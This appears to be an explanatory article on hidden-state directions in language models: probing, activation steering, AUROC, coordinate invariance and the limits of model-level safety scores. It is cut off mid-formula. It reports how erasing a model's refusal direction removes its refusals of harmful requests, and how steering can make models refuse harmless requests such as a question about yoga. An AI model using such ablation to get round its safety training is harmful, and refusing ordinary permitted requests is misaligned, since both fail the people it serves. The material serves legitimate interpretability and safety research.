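# Hidden-State Directions in Language Models: Steering Single Answers, Classifying Single Prompts, and the Limits for Judging a Whole Model

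## Hidden states, directions, and two levels of safety claim

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, appends it and repeats. Along the way it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, which researchers call hidden states or activations. Since about 2023, some safety researchers have worked with these numbers as well as with the text. They look for a direction in the hidden states that is associated with a concept, such as the harmfulness of a request. They then shift hidden states along that direction to change an answer, or measure how far a prompt's hidden state lies along it to estimate the prompt's risk. Both uses deal with one prompt or one answer at a time. Researchers disagree about whether hidden states and directions can also support a claim about the safety of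 a whole model.

### From a prompt to hidden states

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, describes the path from prompt to answer in five steps. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary; "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns that number into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and the model adds information about the token's place in the prompt. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Finally, the system picks one token and repeats the process with that token added to the input.

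Hidden states arise in the stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, a rule that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out as

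h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

The hidden state h at a given layer is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. Technical papers such as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) call this running sum the residual stream.

A model produces one hidden state for each token at each layer. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, work with models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Each hidden state in their models has several thousand entries, and a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states in the Llama model. Anyone who wants to read one has to choose a layer and a token.

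### Why the last prompt token

The usual choice of token is the last one in the prompt. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the hidden state at the last token can reflect the whole prompt. The model also produces the first token of its answer from this state, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) notes.

In a chat model, "the last token" is ambiguous. The software wraps the user's message in a template, a set of fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) distinguishes the last token of the instruction from the last token of the template. The template tokens are the same for every request, but their hidden states differ because attention brings in information from the request. Across 15 models, Mishra and colleagues found that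 the state at the end of the instruction is largely independent of whether a given model then refuses, while the state just before the reply tracks that decision. Two probes described as reading "the last token" may therefore measure different things.

Sadeghi and Becker compared the usual practice of scoring only the last token with two alternatives, averaging over all tokens and taking the highest score of any token. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, in three models. Using the last token was significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse, but the highest-score method was at a disadvantage because its direction came from last-token states. Relying on the last token also has a known weakness with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a harmful request past a model's safety training. Experiments in *Before the Last Token* (2026) show that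 signs of harm that a probe can detect in the middle of such a prompt may be gone by its final token.

### Mean difference, probe and steering

The commonest way to get a direction needs no training. A researcher collects some prompts that have the concept and some that lack it, runs them all through the model, and records the hidden state of each at the chosen layer and token. The mean difference is the average of the first group minus the average of the second:

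v = μ₁ − μ₀.

It is a vector with as many entries as the hidden state itself.

To use v as a probe, one takes the dot product of v with the hidden state of a new prompt: multiply matching entries and add up the results. The sum, v · h, is the probe score, and the probe flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. To use v for steering, one changes the hidden state while the model is running,

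h′ = h + αv,

and lets the remaining layers carry on from h′. The strength α sets the size of the push, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay as they were. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, put the contrast briefly: steering writes to the hidden states and probes read them.

As an invented example, suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts have the hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two harmless ones have (1, 1) and (1, 3). The harmful average is (4, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), so the mean difference is (3, 0). The second number varies from prompt to prompt, but its average is the same in both groups, so it doesn't affect the score. A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages, (2.5, 2), which is 3 × 2.5 + 0 × 2 = 7.5. The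 harmful prompts score 9 and 15 and the harmless ones both score 3, so the threshold separates them.

A new prompt has the hidden state (3, 2). Its score is 9, so the probe flags it. Steering with α = −1 subtracts the direction and moves the state to (0, 2), where the score is 0. The later layers then continue from a state on the harmless side of the line. The lower score follows from the arithmetic, but only an experiment on the real model can show how steering affects the text it generates.

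### Recall, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a harmless prompt with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, has the hidden state (4, 6). It scores 12, so the probe wrongly flags it. With the four original prompts, there are now two harmful prompts and three harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags, which is two out of two. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, which is one out of three. Raising the threshold to 13 removes the false positive but also makes the probe miss one of the harmful prompts, so recall drops to one half. A reader therefore can't judge the probe well from either rate alone.

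AUROC, also written AUC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It measures the chance that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. The five prompts form six such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Even when a probe has a high AUROC, the operator has to set a threshold, and that threshold can flag a different share of safe responses on new data. One of the probes that Guan and colleagues tested on complete exchanges of prompt and response had an AUROC of 0.982. They set its threshold on one batch of data so that it would flag 1 percent of safe responses, but it flagged 3.9 percent on the test data. In a service that gives a million safe responses, this would mean 39,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

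The false alarm in the example also shows that the mean difference is not always the best detector. Among the harmful prompts, the two numbers rise together, which the mean difference does not account for. The direction (2, −1) does, giving the harmful prompts scores of 5 and 7 and the two original harmless ones 1 and −1, with the midpoint at 3. The question about the frozen process now scores 2 and is classified as harmless. Statisticians call this direction the Fisher discriminant. It adjusts the mean difference for how examples spread within each group. Many researchers instead use a training procedure to learn the weights from labeled examples, as with the linear probe in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026).

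Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between a stabilized Fisher discriminant and the plain mean difference. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best detectors lay near the Fisher end and reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. This held in all three of their models, so a direction that detects a concept well may not be the right one for changing the model's answers. For the same reason, the phrase "the harmfulness direction" is imprecise even when it refers to a single model.

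### Where the idea came from

Researchers were doing arithmetic on learned vectors before today's chat models existed. Work on word vectors in 2013 showed that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Computer vision researchers later found that they could make a generated face smile by shifting the image model's internal vector.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) applied a very simple version, called activation addition, to language models. They ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through a model and subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love" at a single layer. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it while the model processed another prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered model with a declaration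 of love. They also tested a direction built from prompts about weddings in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose hidden states have 1,600 entries. Adding it at the best layer made more than 90 percent of continuations mention weddings, compared with about 2 percent without steering. The effect was stronger the later the layer where the direction was added, up to the sixth, and then declined.

Mean-difference steering has since become "the dominant recipe", according to *TopoSteer* (2026), and the experiments there again found that a direction for a concept works only at some layers. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering at early layers did almost nothing, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers left the model worse than no steering at all.

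Two months after the work on activation addition, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the field in *Representation Engineering* and divided it into reading and control. To find a direction for harmfulness, they paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 benign ones and computed the main axis along which the paired hidden states of Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, differed. Using this direction, they could distinguish new harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 90 percent accuracy. For control, they added or subtracted a direction, as in the formula above, or removed the component along it. In the two-number example, subtraction changes (5, 3) to (2, 3), while removal changes it to (0, 3). When they added the harmfulness direction, the model refused harmful requests under attack more often, but it also refused more harmless requests.

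They also set a standard of evidence that still applies. Reading a concept accurately from a direction shows only that the two are correlated. To show that the direction has a causal role, one has to change the hidden state and observe a change in behavior.

Experiments show that a single direction can capture a concept, though the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Researchers call the general idea the linear representation hypothesis. Braun distinguishes a weak form, in which some concepts correspond roughly to directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all do. He considers the weak form well supported and the strong form almost certainly false for these models. Probing and steering need only the weak form, as long as the concept being studied is one that corresponds roughly to a direction.

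### Prompt level and model level

A probe score describes one prompt and a steering intervention changes one answer, so both are prompt-level. Even at this level, it matters what a score measures. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to recognize harmful requests and another to predict unsafe responses, both using the same kind of hidden state from the end of the prompt. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, the first probe returned 0.998 and the second 0.069. Both were right, since the request was harmful and the model refused it, but the first score would have been badly wrong as a forecast of the model's response.

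A model-level safety indicator is a number that describes how safe a whole model is, so that it can be compared with other models or with other versions of itself. The established way to get such a number is red-teaming, in which testers send the model many prompts written to draw out harmful answers, and a human or another model judges the replies. Guan and colleagues, for example, measured how often models complied with harmful requests wrapped in a well-known jailbreak. Averaged over three models, the rate was 41 percent. It fell to 3 percent after safety training, then rose to 44 percent when they trained the safer versions further on ordinary, harmless data. These figures measure the models' behavior and allow direct comparison between versions.

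Probe scores cannot be combined into a number of that kind, partly because their units differ between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, the typical variance of a hidden-state entry within one class of texts was about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma-3-12B, so a raw score of 9 does not mean the same thing in both. The axes also differ, so a direction from one model has no set meaning in another until someone fits a map between the two spaces.

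AUROC measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate inside a model. It has no units, but comparing models by it would not show which is safer, because a model could separate the prompts perfectly and still answer all of them.

In November 2025, Lin, Yang and colleagues stated these difficulties as a general claim in *N-GLARE*. They wrote that existing work uses concept directions primarily at the prompt level, to steer individual generations or to classify the risk of a specific input. They added that such techniques are "typically model-specific" and do not "directly" yield a number for a whole model's safety that could be compared between architectures or checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). They present this as a description of the field rather than as a result, and use it to motivate their own proposal, a safety score for whole models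 computed from hidden states. A year later, Li and colleagues drew the same distinction between moderating inputs and evaluating whole models, as N-GLARE does.

In this claim, "typically" allows for exceptions, and "directly" leaves room for a model-level score that takes more work than reading off a direction. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues write less carefully that such directions often "lack transferability across models". That is hard to defend as a general rule, because Sadeghi and Becker used fitted linear maps to transfer directions between three models and found that the directions kept much of their function.

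Researchers can test whether directions are model-specific by moving them from one model to another and checking whether they still detect or steer. To test whether hidden states can yield a model-level indicator, they would need to build a score and compare its ranking of models with the ranking from red-teaming, preferably on models that weren't used to design the score.

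## Theory: why a direction belongs to the model it was measured in

Training rewards a language model for predicting text well, and many different arrangements of the numbers in its hidden states lead to exactly the same predictions. A direction is a list of numbers that makes sense in only one of those arrangements, so it can fail when copied unchanged into another model, even if the two models behave alike.

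The two-number example shows this. We can build a second model by swapping the two numbers in every hidden state. Every weight that read or wrote one number now reads or writes the other, so the second model answers every prompt as the first one did. Its harmful prompts have the hidden states (1, 3) and (3, 5), and its harmless ones have (1, 1) and (3, 1). The first model's direction, (3, 0), gives scores of 3 and 9 to both the harmful prompts and the harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

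Steering with the old direction also fails in the second model. The prompt that was at (3, 2) in the first model is now at (2, 3). Subtracting (3, 0) moves it to (−1, 3), which doesn't change the second number, the one that now corresponds to harm. Measuring the mean difference again in the second model gives (0, 3). With this new direction, the concept is as easy to find as before, and the scores are the same as in the first model, 9 and 15 for the harmful prompts and 3 and 3 for the harmless ones.

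### Changing coordinates without changing the model

Swapping is one case of a general operation. A matrix M turns one vector into another by taking weighted sums of its entries, and M is invertible if a second matrix, M⁻¹, undoes it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, work through the general case for a simplified layer that multiplies the hidden state h by weights W, adds a constant b and applies a nonlinear function σ. They replace h with Mh and W with WM⁻¹. The layer's output stays the same, because M⁻¹ cancels M:

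σ(WM⁻¹ · Mh + b) = σ(Wh + b).

A steering vector has to change along with the hidden states. Since M(h + αv) = Mh + α(Mv), the vector that has the old effect in the new coordinates is Mv. A probe w changes differently. It has to give each prompt its old score, so the new probe w′ must satisfy w′ · Mh = w · h, and the solution is

w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw,

where the raised T stands for the transpose, which exchanges a matrix's rows and columns.

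Steering vectors and probes therefore follow different rules, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain that the two differ because a steering vector is a step from one hidden state to another, while a probe is a rule that turns a hidden state into a number. They prove that there is no general way to convert one into the other without first choosing how to measure lengths and angles.

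Suppose a third model adds the first number of every hidden state to the second, so that (3, 2) becomes (3, 5), and its later weights undo the addition. Its mean difference is (3, 3), which is the correct steering vector for this model, but the probe that keeps the old scores is still (3, 0). If a researcher uses (3, 3) as the probe, the harmful prompts score 21 and 39, the two original harmless prompts score 9 and 15, and the harmless question about the frozen computer process scores 42. The AUROC over these five prompts drops from 0.83 to 0.67, even though the model's answers haven't changed.

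The Fisher discriminant avoids this problem. When recomputed in the third model, it is (3, −1) and gives all five prompts exactly the same scores as before. The change of coordinates alters both the averages and the spread within each group, and the Fisher discriminant corrects for that spread.

### What normalization rules out

Not every M works in a real language model. Each layer normalizes the hidden state before using it, usually with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by a constant. For example, the states (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so RMSNorm shrinks them by the same factor. If M doubles the first number, they become (6, 4) and (10, 0), with lengths of about 7.2 and 10, and RMSNorm now shrinks the second state more than the first. The next weight matrix can halve the first number again, but it can't also undo scaling that differs from state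 to state.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that a fixed weight matrix can undo M after normalization only if M is made up of rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale. M has to change the length of every vector by the same factor, and only those operations do so. Strictly speaking, even the scale is fixed, because RMSNorm adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. LayerNorm, an older alternative, also allows M to add the same amount to every entry, because it first subtracts the average of the entries.

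The argument still holds for real models, with two complications. RMSNorm usually multiplies each entry by a learned gain, and unequal gains would tie the model to particular axes. But engineers can fold the gains into the next weight matrix without changing the output, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Every layer also adds its update to the same running sum, so the token embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix must share one rotation, as *ARO* (2026) shows.

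*QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to run language models with four-bit numbers. It relies on a theorem that one can rotate the hidden states between layers without changing the output. Someone who measured a direction in a model before such a rotation and applied it afterwards would repeat the mistake in the swapped example.

So normalization excludes the third model in the example but not the second, since swapping two coordinates is a reflection. Allowing only rotations and reflections also simplifies the rules, because (M⁻¹)ᵀ then equals M. Steering vectors and probes therefore change in the same way, and a newly measured mean difference detects as well as the original did. Many transformations are still possible, since a rotation of hidden states with 4,096 entries, the number in Llama-3.1-8B, has about 8.4 million independent angles.

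Yao and colleagues classify common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The table's rows on angles and lengths are based on their list, and the AUROC rows follow from the algebra above.

| Quantity | Any invertible M | Rotation, reflection and scaling | Rotation and reflection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of a direction | changes | changes | changes |
| Length of a hidden state or a steering push | changes | changes | same |
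| Angle between two steering directions in one model | changes | same | same |
| AUROC of a mean difference measured afresh | changes | same | same |
| AUROC of a Fisher discriminant measured afresh | same | same | same |

Vectors inside the attention part of a layer can be changed in more ways without affecting the model's output. Attention takes the dot product of a "query" vector from one token and a "key" vector from another, so any invertible change to the queries leaves the result the same if the keys change to compensate. Position encodings reduce this freedom in many current models but don't remove it. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles and lengths among queries, or among keys, are not properties of what the model computes. This problem is smaller for directions measured in the residual stream.

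Training produces one particular set of weights, and the directions in it are facts about the model that a company actually runs. Yao and colleagues accept this objection, but they argue that a quantity that changes under a harmless re-expression belongs to those weights and the training run that produced them. Anyone who wants to claim more has to show that the quantity is stable across training runs. The objection holds for a team that monitors one fixed model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to compare models.

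### Several directions can steer one model alike

A direction belongs to one model, but that model can have several directions for the same concept. Later layers respond weakly to many changes in a hidden state, so adding one of these changes to a steering vector has little effect on the answer. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove this for small pushes, where the model's response is nearly linear.

They then tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They computed a mean difference for each trait from 50 pairs of prompts and added random vectors at right angles to it. Classifiers rated the resulting texts about the same as those from the original vector. The average standardized difference was 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the 0.2 they had set as the limit for a negligible effect.

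A second measurement gave a less clear result. It used an added vector as long as the steering vector and compared the model's raw next-token scores. In Qwen, the added vector moved these scores about as far as steering did. For formality, the shift was 41 with the added vector and 44 with steering, and for truthfulness it was 118 and 113. But the added vectors had little effect on the trait that the classifiers rated. These results support the modest conclusion that successful steering doesn't identify one direction as the model's own representation of a concept.

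### Why the best detector need not steer best

The best direction for detecting which group a hidden state belongs to may not be the best for steering it from one group to the other. In the original example, the harmful average is (4, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2). Subtracting the mean difference, (3, 0), moves the harmful average exactly onto the harmless one. The Fisher discriminant, (2, −1), is the better detector but steers less accurately, because it uses the second number only to cancel variation within the groups. Subtracting 1.5 times this vector moves the harmful average to (1, 3.5), which has the same first number as the harmless average but a higher second number than any of the four original prompts.

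Sadeghi and Becker generated their range of directions between the two kinds with one formula:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v,

which they then scale to length 1. Here v is the mean difference. The matrix Σ is the within-class covariance, which records how much each entry varies inside the groups and how entries vary together. I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors as they are, and λ is a number that the researcher chooses. When λ is small, the correction for spread is strong. When λ is very large, λI swamps Σ and only the mean difference is left.

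λ is expressed in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per entry, which is 0.75 in the example. At λ = τ the direction is proportional to (7, −2), and at λ = 10τ it is proportional to (17, −1), which is already close to the mean difference. With the direction (7, −2), the question about the frozen process scores 16, below the two harmful prompts at 19 and 29. With the mean difference, its score fell between theirs.

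In a real model, λ also makes the calculation possible. Hidden states have thousands of entries and the researchers had fewer examples than that, so Σ has no inverse. For the same reason, the direction at small λ isn't a true Fisher discriminant. As λ approaches zero, it becomes the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the variation observed within the groups.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the mean difference and 13 values of λ, from 0.001τ to 1,000τ. They took hidden states from a layer slightly before the middle of each of three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They used 817 questions with 5,882 true and false answers for truthfulness, and 2,000 restaurant and business reviews for sentiment. They computed the directions on half the questions or reviews and tested them on the rest.

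Steering harder along a direction increases both the intended effect and the side effects. All directions were therefore compared at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured by how much steering changed next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive against negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

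In all three models and for both concepts, the best detectors were at τ or 3τ, and steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, steering with the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of steering with the mean difference.

For sentiment, too, the best directions for detection and steering differed in every case when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both. Sentiment had first looked like an exception because the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better. In that test, however, the probe used up to 120 words of each review, while steering used only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. With the same texts, the advantage of the in-between direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

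Repeating the test at ten layers in each model showed the same separation in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where steering with the mean difference had almost no effect.

Most of these results fit the assumption that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behavior. If so, much of a push along a direction near the probe end has no effect on the behavior, and the limit on side effects prevents a push strong enough to compensate. Predictions based on this assumption correlated with the measured steering curves at 0.91 or higher in all six cases, though they underestimated the effects in Gemma.

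The exact values of λ may not hold for refusals in free text, because neither concept was harmfulness and the measurements were of the probabilities of fixed answers and words.

### Thresholds and strengths don't carry over either

Even if two models had their axes in the same order, the values along those axes could differ greatly in scale. Based on Sadeghi and Becker's variance figures, a typical entry differs from its group's average by about 0.1 in LLaMA and by 63 to 84 in Gemma, so a threshold set on one model's raw scores is useless in the other.

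Steering strength also depends on the model. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, a hidden state had a length of about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A push of length 5 is therefore about half the length of a hidden state in LLaMA but one eight-thousandth in Gemma. They set each push as a fraction of the hidden state's length to account for this, but no single fraction suited all three models. They used 0.1 as the reference strength in LLaMA and Qwen, but 0.01 in Gemma, because 0.1 had a side effect about 100 times larger there.

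Different conventions for scaling vectors add to the confusion. Yao and colleagues point out that activation addition leaves the steering vector at its measured length, while a later method, contrastive activation addition, rescales vectors so that different behaviors get the same length. A coefficient of 2 can therefore change the hidden state by different amounts in two papers about the same model. Removing the component along a direction, the other kind of control, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the vector's length.

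### What a model-level number would need

A direction assigns a score to a prompt. To score a whole model, researchers also need a stated population of prompts, a unit that all the models share, and a tested relation between the score and behavior.

The population of prompts matters because a single number has to summarize many scores. In the original example, the mean-difference score averages 12 over the harmful prompts and 7.5 over all four prompts. Both averages are correct, but they measure different things, and neither can be used to compare two models scored on different prompts. Even Lin and colleagues' formal definition of a model-level signal takes a prompt as well as a model, so someone still has to decide which prompts to average over and whether rare but dangerous ones should count for more.

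Scores in a shared unit must stay the same under the changes of coordinates described above. If a rotation changes a model's safety score but not its answers, the score partly reflects the choice of axes. Lin and colleagues try to meet this requirement by whitening the hidden states. They subtract the average hidden state for harmless prompts, find the main axes along which the hidden states for those prompts vary, and rescale each axis so that the variance along it is 1. This removes differences in scale, such as that between a length of 10 and one of 40,000.

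Whitening scales each model's hidden states by their spread on harmless prompts, so the unit of distance depends on which prompts the researcher picks. It also doesn't align the axes across models, so the first whitened axis in one model may have nothing to do with the first in another. A prompt that lies three units from the harmless average in two models may be equally unusual in both but more likely to draw a harmful answer from one of them.

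That last gap is why a score's relation to behavior needs its own test. Two models could have identical weights up to layer 14 and different weights after it, so that one refuses harmful requests and the other answers them. Both would produce the same hidden states at layer 14, so any score computed there would also be the same, however carefully the researcher chose the prompts and the unit. Reading later layers could reveal a difference, but only a comparison with the models' answers would show that the score tracked the difference in behavior. Lin and colleagues include this comparison in their definition, which requires the signal to approximate a judge's verdict on the generated text.

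### What the theory leaves open

The coordinate argument shows that the directions in two models need not match, but the models may still be related. In the swapped example, exchanging the two numbers is a simple map that turns every direction in one model into the corresponding direction in the other. Independently trained models might also be similar up to a simple map, but we can't tell from algebra alone whether they are.

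If such a map exists, steering vectors and probes must be converted differently. Suppose that model B's hidden state is roughly Mh + b when model A's is h. A steering vector v then becomes Mv, and the constant b cancels because v is the difference between two states. A probe w needs the reverse map, from B to A, and becomes Nᵀw, where N is that map's matrix. Sadeghi and Becker fit the two maps separately because a map between hidden states of different lengths has no exact inverse.

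Finding a linear map that fits one model's hidden states to another's is not enough to show that the models are similar. Yao and colleagues cite the known problem that when hidden states have at least as many entries as there are test prompts, a sufficiently flexible linear map can generally match the two sets exactly, whatever the second model is. With 4,096 entries, a perfect fit on 128 prompts would therefore be no evidence of similarity. The map has to work on texts that weren't used to fit it. If researchers instead required all distances between hidden states to agree exactly, almost no two models would pass. Calling two models "similar" therefore means little without stating which maps are allowed.

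Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models trained on different data move toward a shared representation of the world as they grow. This Platonic Representation Hypothesis would explain why a simple map between two models might exist. Murphy and Brostow ask when that map would be a rotation. They look at the direction that most promotes each word and at how a push along it affects all the other words. Apart from overall scale, a rotation links the two models' sets of directions exactly when these side effects are the same in both models.

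Normalization can't guarantee that agreement, since it restricts each model separately. Murphy and Brostow also replaced LayerNorm in a small vision model with a function that doesn't normalize, and a rotation did no worse relative to the best linear map than it had with LayerNorm. They conjecture that the agreement comes from the shared world behind the training data, and leave testing this to future work. In measured transfers between models, fitted maps preserve much of what a direction does. But even a perfect map would only put two models into common coordinates. Finding out which one is safer would still require a comparison with their answers.

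## Experiments on steering single answers

A steering experiment compares a model's answers to the same prompts with and without a push along a direction in its hidden states. The results depend on several choices that the formula for the push leaves open.

### How an experiment runs

A steering experiment starts with two sets of texts that differ in the concept to be steered. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to find a direction for refusal. Another 32 of each kind were used to choose among candidate directions, and none of these instructions appeared in the final tests. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) combined each of 100 harmless instructions with 100 openings of an answer, either refusing ("Sorry I can't") or complying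 ("Sure! Let me"). Both sets contain the same instructions, so they differ only in how the answer begins.

Any other difference between the sets also ends up in the direction. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, showed this by deliberately drawing about 90 percent of the examples for ten concepts from a single cluster of topics. The resulting direction pointed mostly toward the topic, with a cosine of 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale of 0 to 2. They then filtered the direction, keeping only the part in dimensions where examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. With the same skewed data, the filtered direction had a cosine of 0.07 with the topic and scored 0.543.

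The next choice is where to read the hidden states. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists three common source texts: the prompt alone, the prompt with an answer, and the answer alone. Researchers then read either the hidden state at the last token or the average over all tokens. Arditi and colleagues computed a mean difference at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, then used the validation prompts to select one. They added it to every token at the layer it came from. Sadeghi and Becker instead start steering at the last token of the prompt and continue through the answer.

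Researchers who try many steering strengths and report the best result will overstate the effect, so they need to choose the strength on one set of data and measure its effect on another. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths on ten instructions for each concept. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

A strong enough push in any direction changes a model's answers, so a careful experiment also tests a random vector as a control. Even at the same length, the random vector may disturb the model more or less than the real one does. Sadeghi and Becker therefore match the two by the size of their side effects, as they do in their comparison of detecting and steering directions.

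The last step is to judge the answers. Arditi and colleagues searched them for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". This takes little compute, but it also counts a model that apologizes and then complies as refusing. They therefore had a second model, Llama Guard 2, classify each answer as safe or unsafe. In AxBench, a language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for expressing the concept, addressing the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but any 0 makes the overall score 0, so an answer that repeats the concept in broken sentences scores 0. Xenos and colleagues compared a judge of this kind with 23 people, who rated 296 answers. The people and the judge ranked five methods in the same order, although the judge gave lower fluency scores.

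### One direction for refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues ran the best-known steering experiment on safety. They measured a separate refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They then gave the models 100 harmless instructions. The models rarely refused these without steering, but refused them when the direction was added. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, the steered version of Google's Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

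When the researchers instead erased the component along the direction, the models refused far fewer of 100 harmful instructions and gave unsafe answers. This strengthens the causal evidence, because an added vector might trigger refusals through a mechanism the model never normally uses, whereas the erasure result shows that ordinary refusals also depend on something along that direction. It also shows that refusal training in these models is fragile against anyone who can change their hidden states.

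The models refused almost all of the harmful instructions and almost none of the harmless ones, so the direction found by contrasting the two groups could represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of both. Arditi and colleagues present their result as an existence proof. They expect that better methods for finding the direction exist, and they warn that their result may not hold for untested models, especially larger and proprietary ones.

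### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A request may be incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or assume that the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measures directions for 11 categories of refusal. Each direction was computed from at least 32 prompts that call for a refusal and an equal number of harmless prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety and content policy were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

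Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction in turn. Their test set had 200 prompts in four equal groups: harmful prompts that the unsteered model refused, harmful prompts that it answered, harmless prompts that it refused, and harmless prompts that it answered. So without steering, each model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. The table gives the percentages after steering.

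| Model | Ten directions: harmful refused | Ten directions: harmless refused | "Incomplete request" direction: harmful / harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96–100 | 93–100 | 92 / 94 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88–100 | 85–100 | 65 / 70 |
| Qwen-7B | 93–97 | 90–100 | 50 / 47 |

Steering with ten of the eleven directions made the models refuse almost everything. The share of prompts they handled correctly stayed at about half, because every gain on harmful prompts came with a similar loss on harmless ones. The remaining direction, for incomplete requests, had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen.

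These figures alone are weak evidence that the directions are interchangeable, since steering along any two directions looks alike once a model refuses nearly everything. But Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering. Refusals rose more slowly along the directions for missing information and abilities, but refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together. The wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. Steering along the "humanizing" direction made models stress that they aren't human, while the safety directions produced warnings about harm or illegality.

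To explain the overlap, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A small core of dictionary entries was active in all kinds of refusal, and a larger set of entries went with particular topics or styles. The 11 directions can therefore point different ways and still share the part that makes the model refuse. That shared part is only part of the mechanism, because the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety after the researchers removed the safety direction.

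### Steering only the prompts that need it

A model that refuses everything is useless, so steering toward refusal needs a way to leave harmless prompts alone. Lee and colleagues use two directions for this. A condition vector c decides whether to steer, and a behavior vector v changes the answer:

h′ = h + f · αv,

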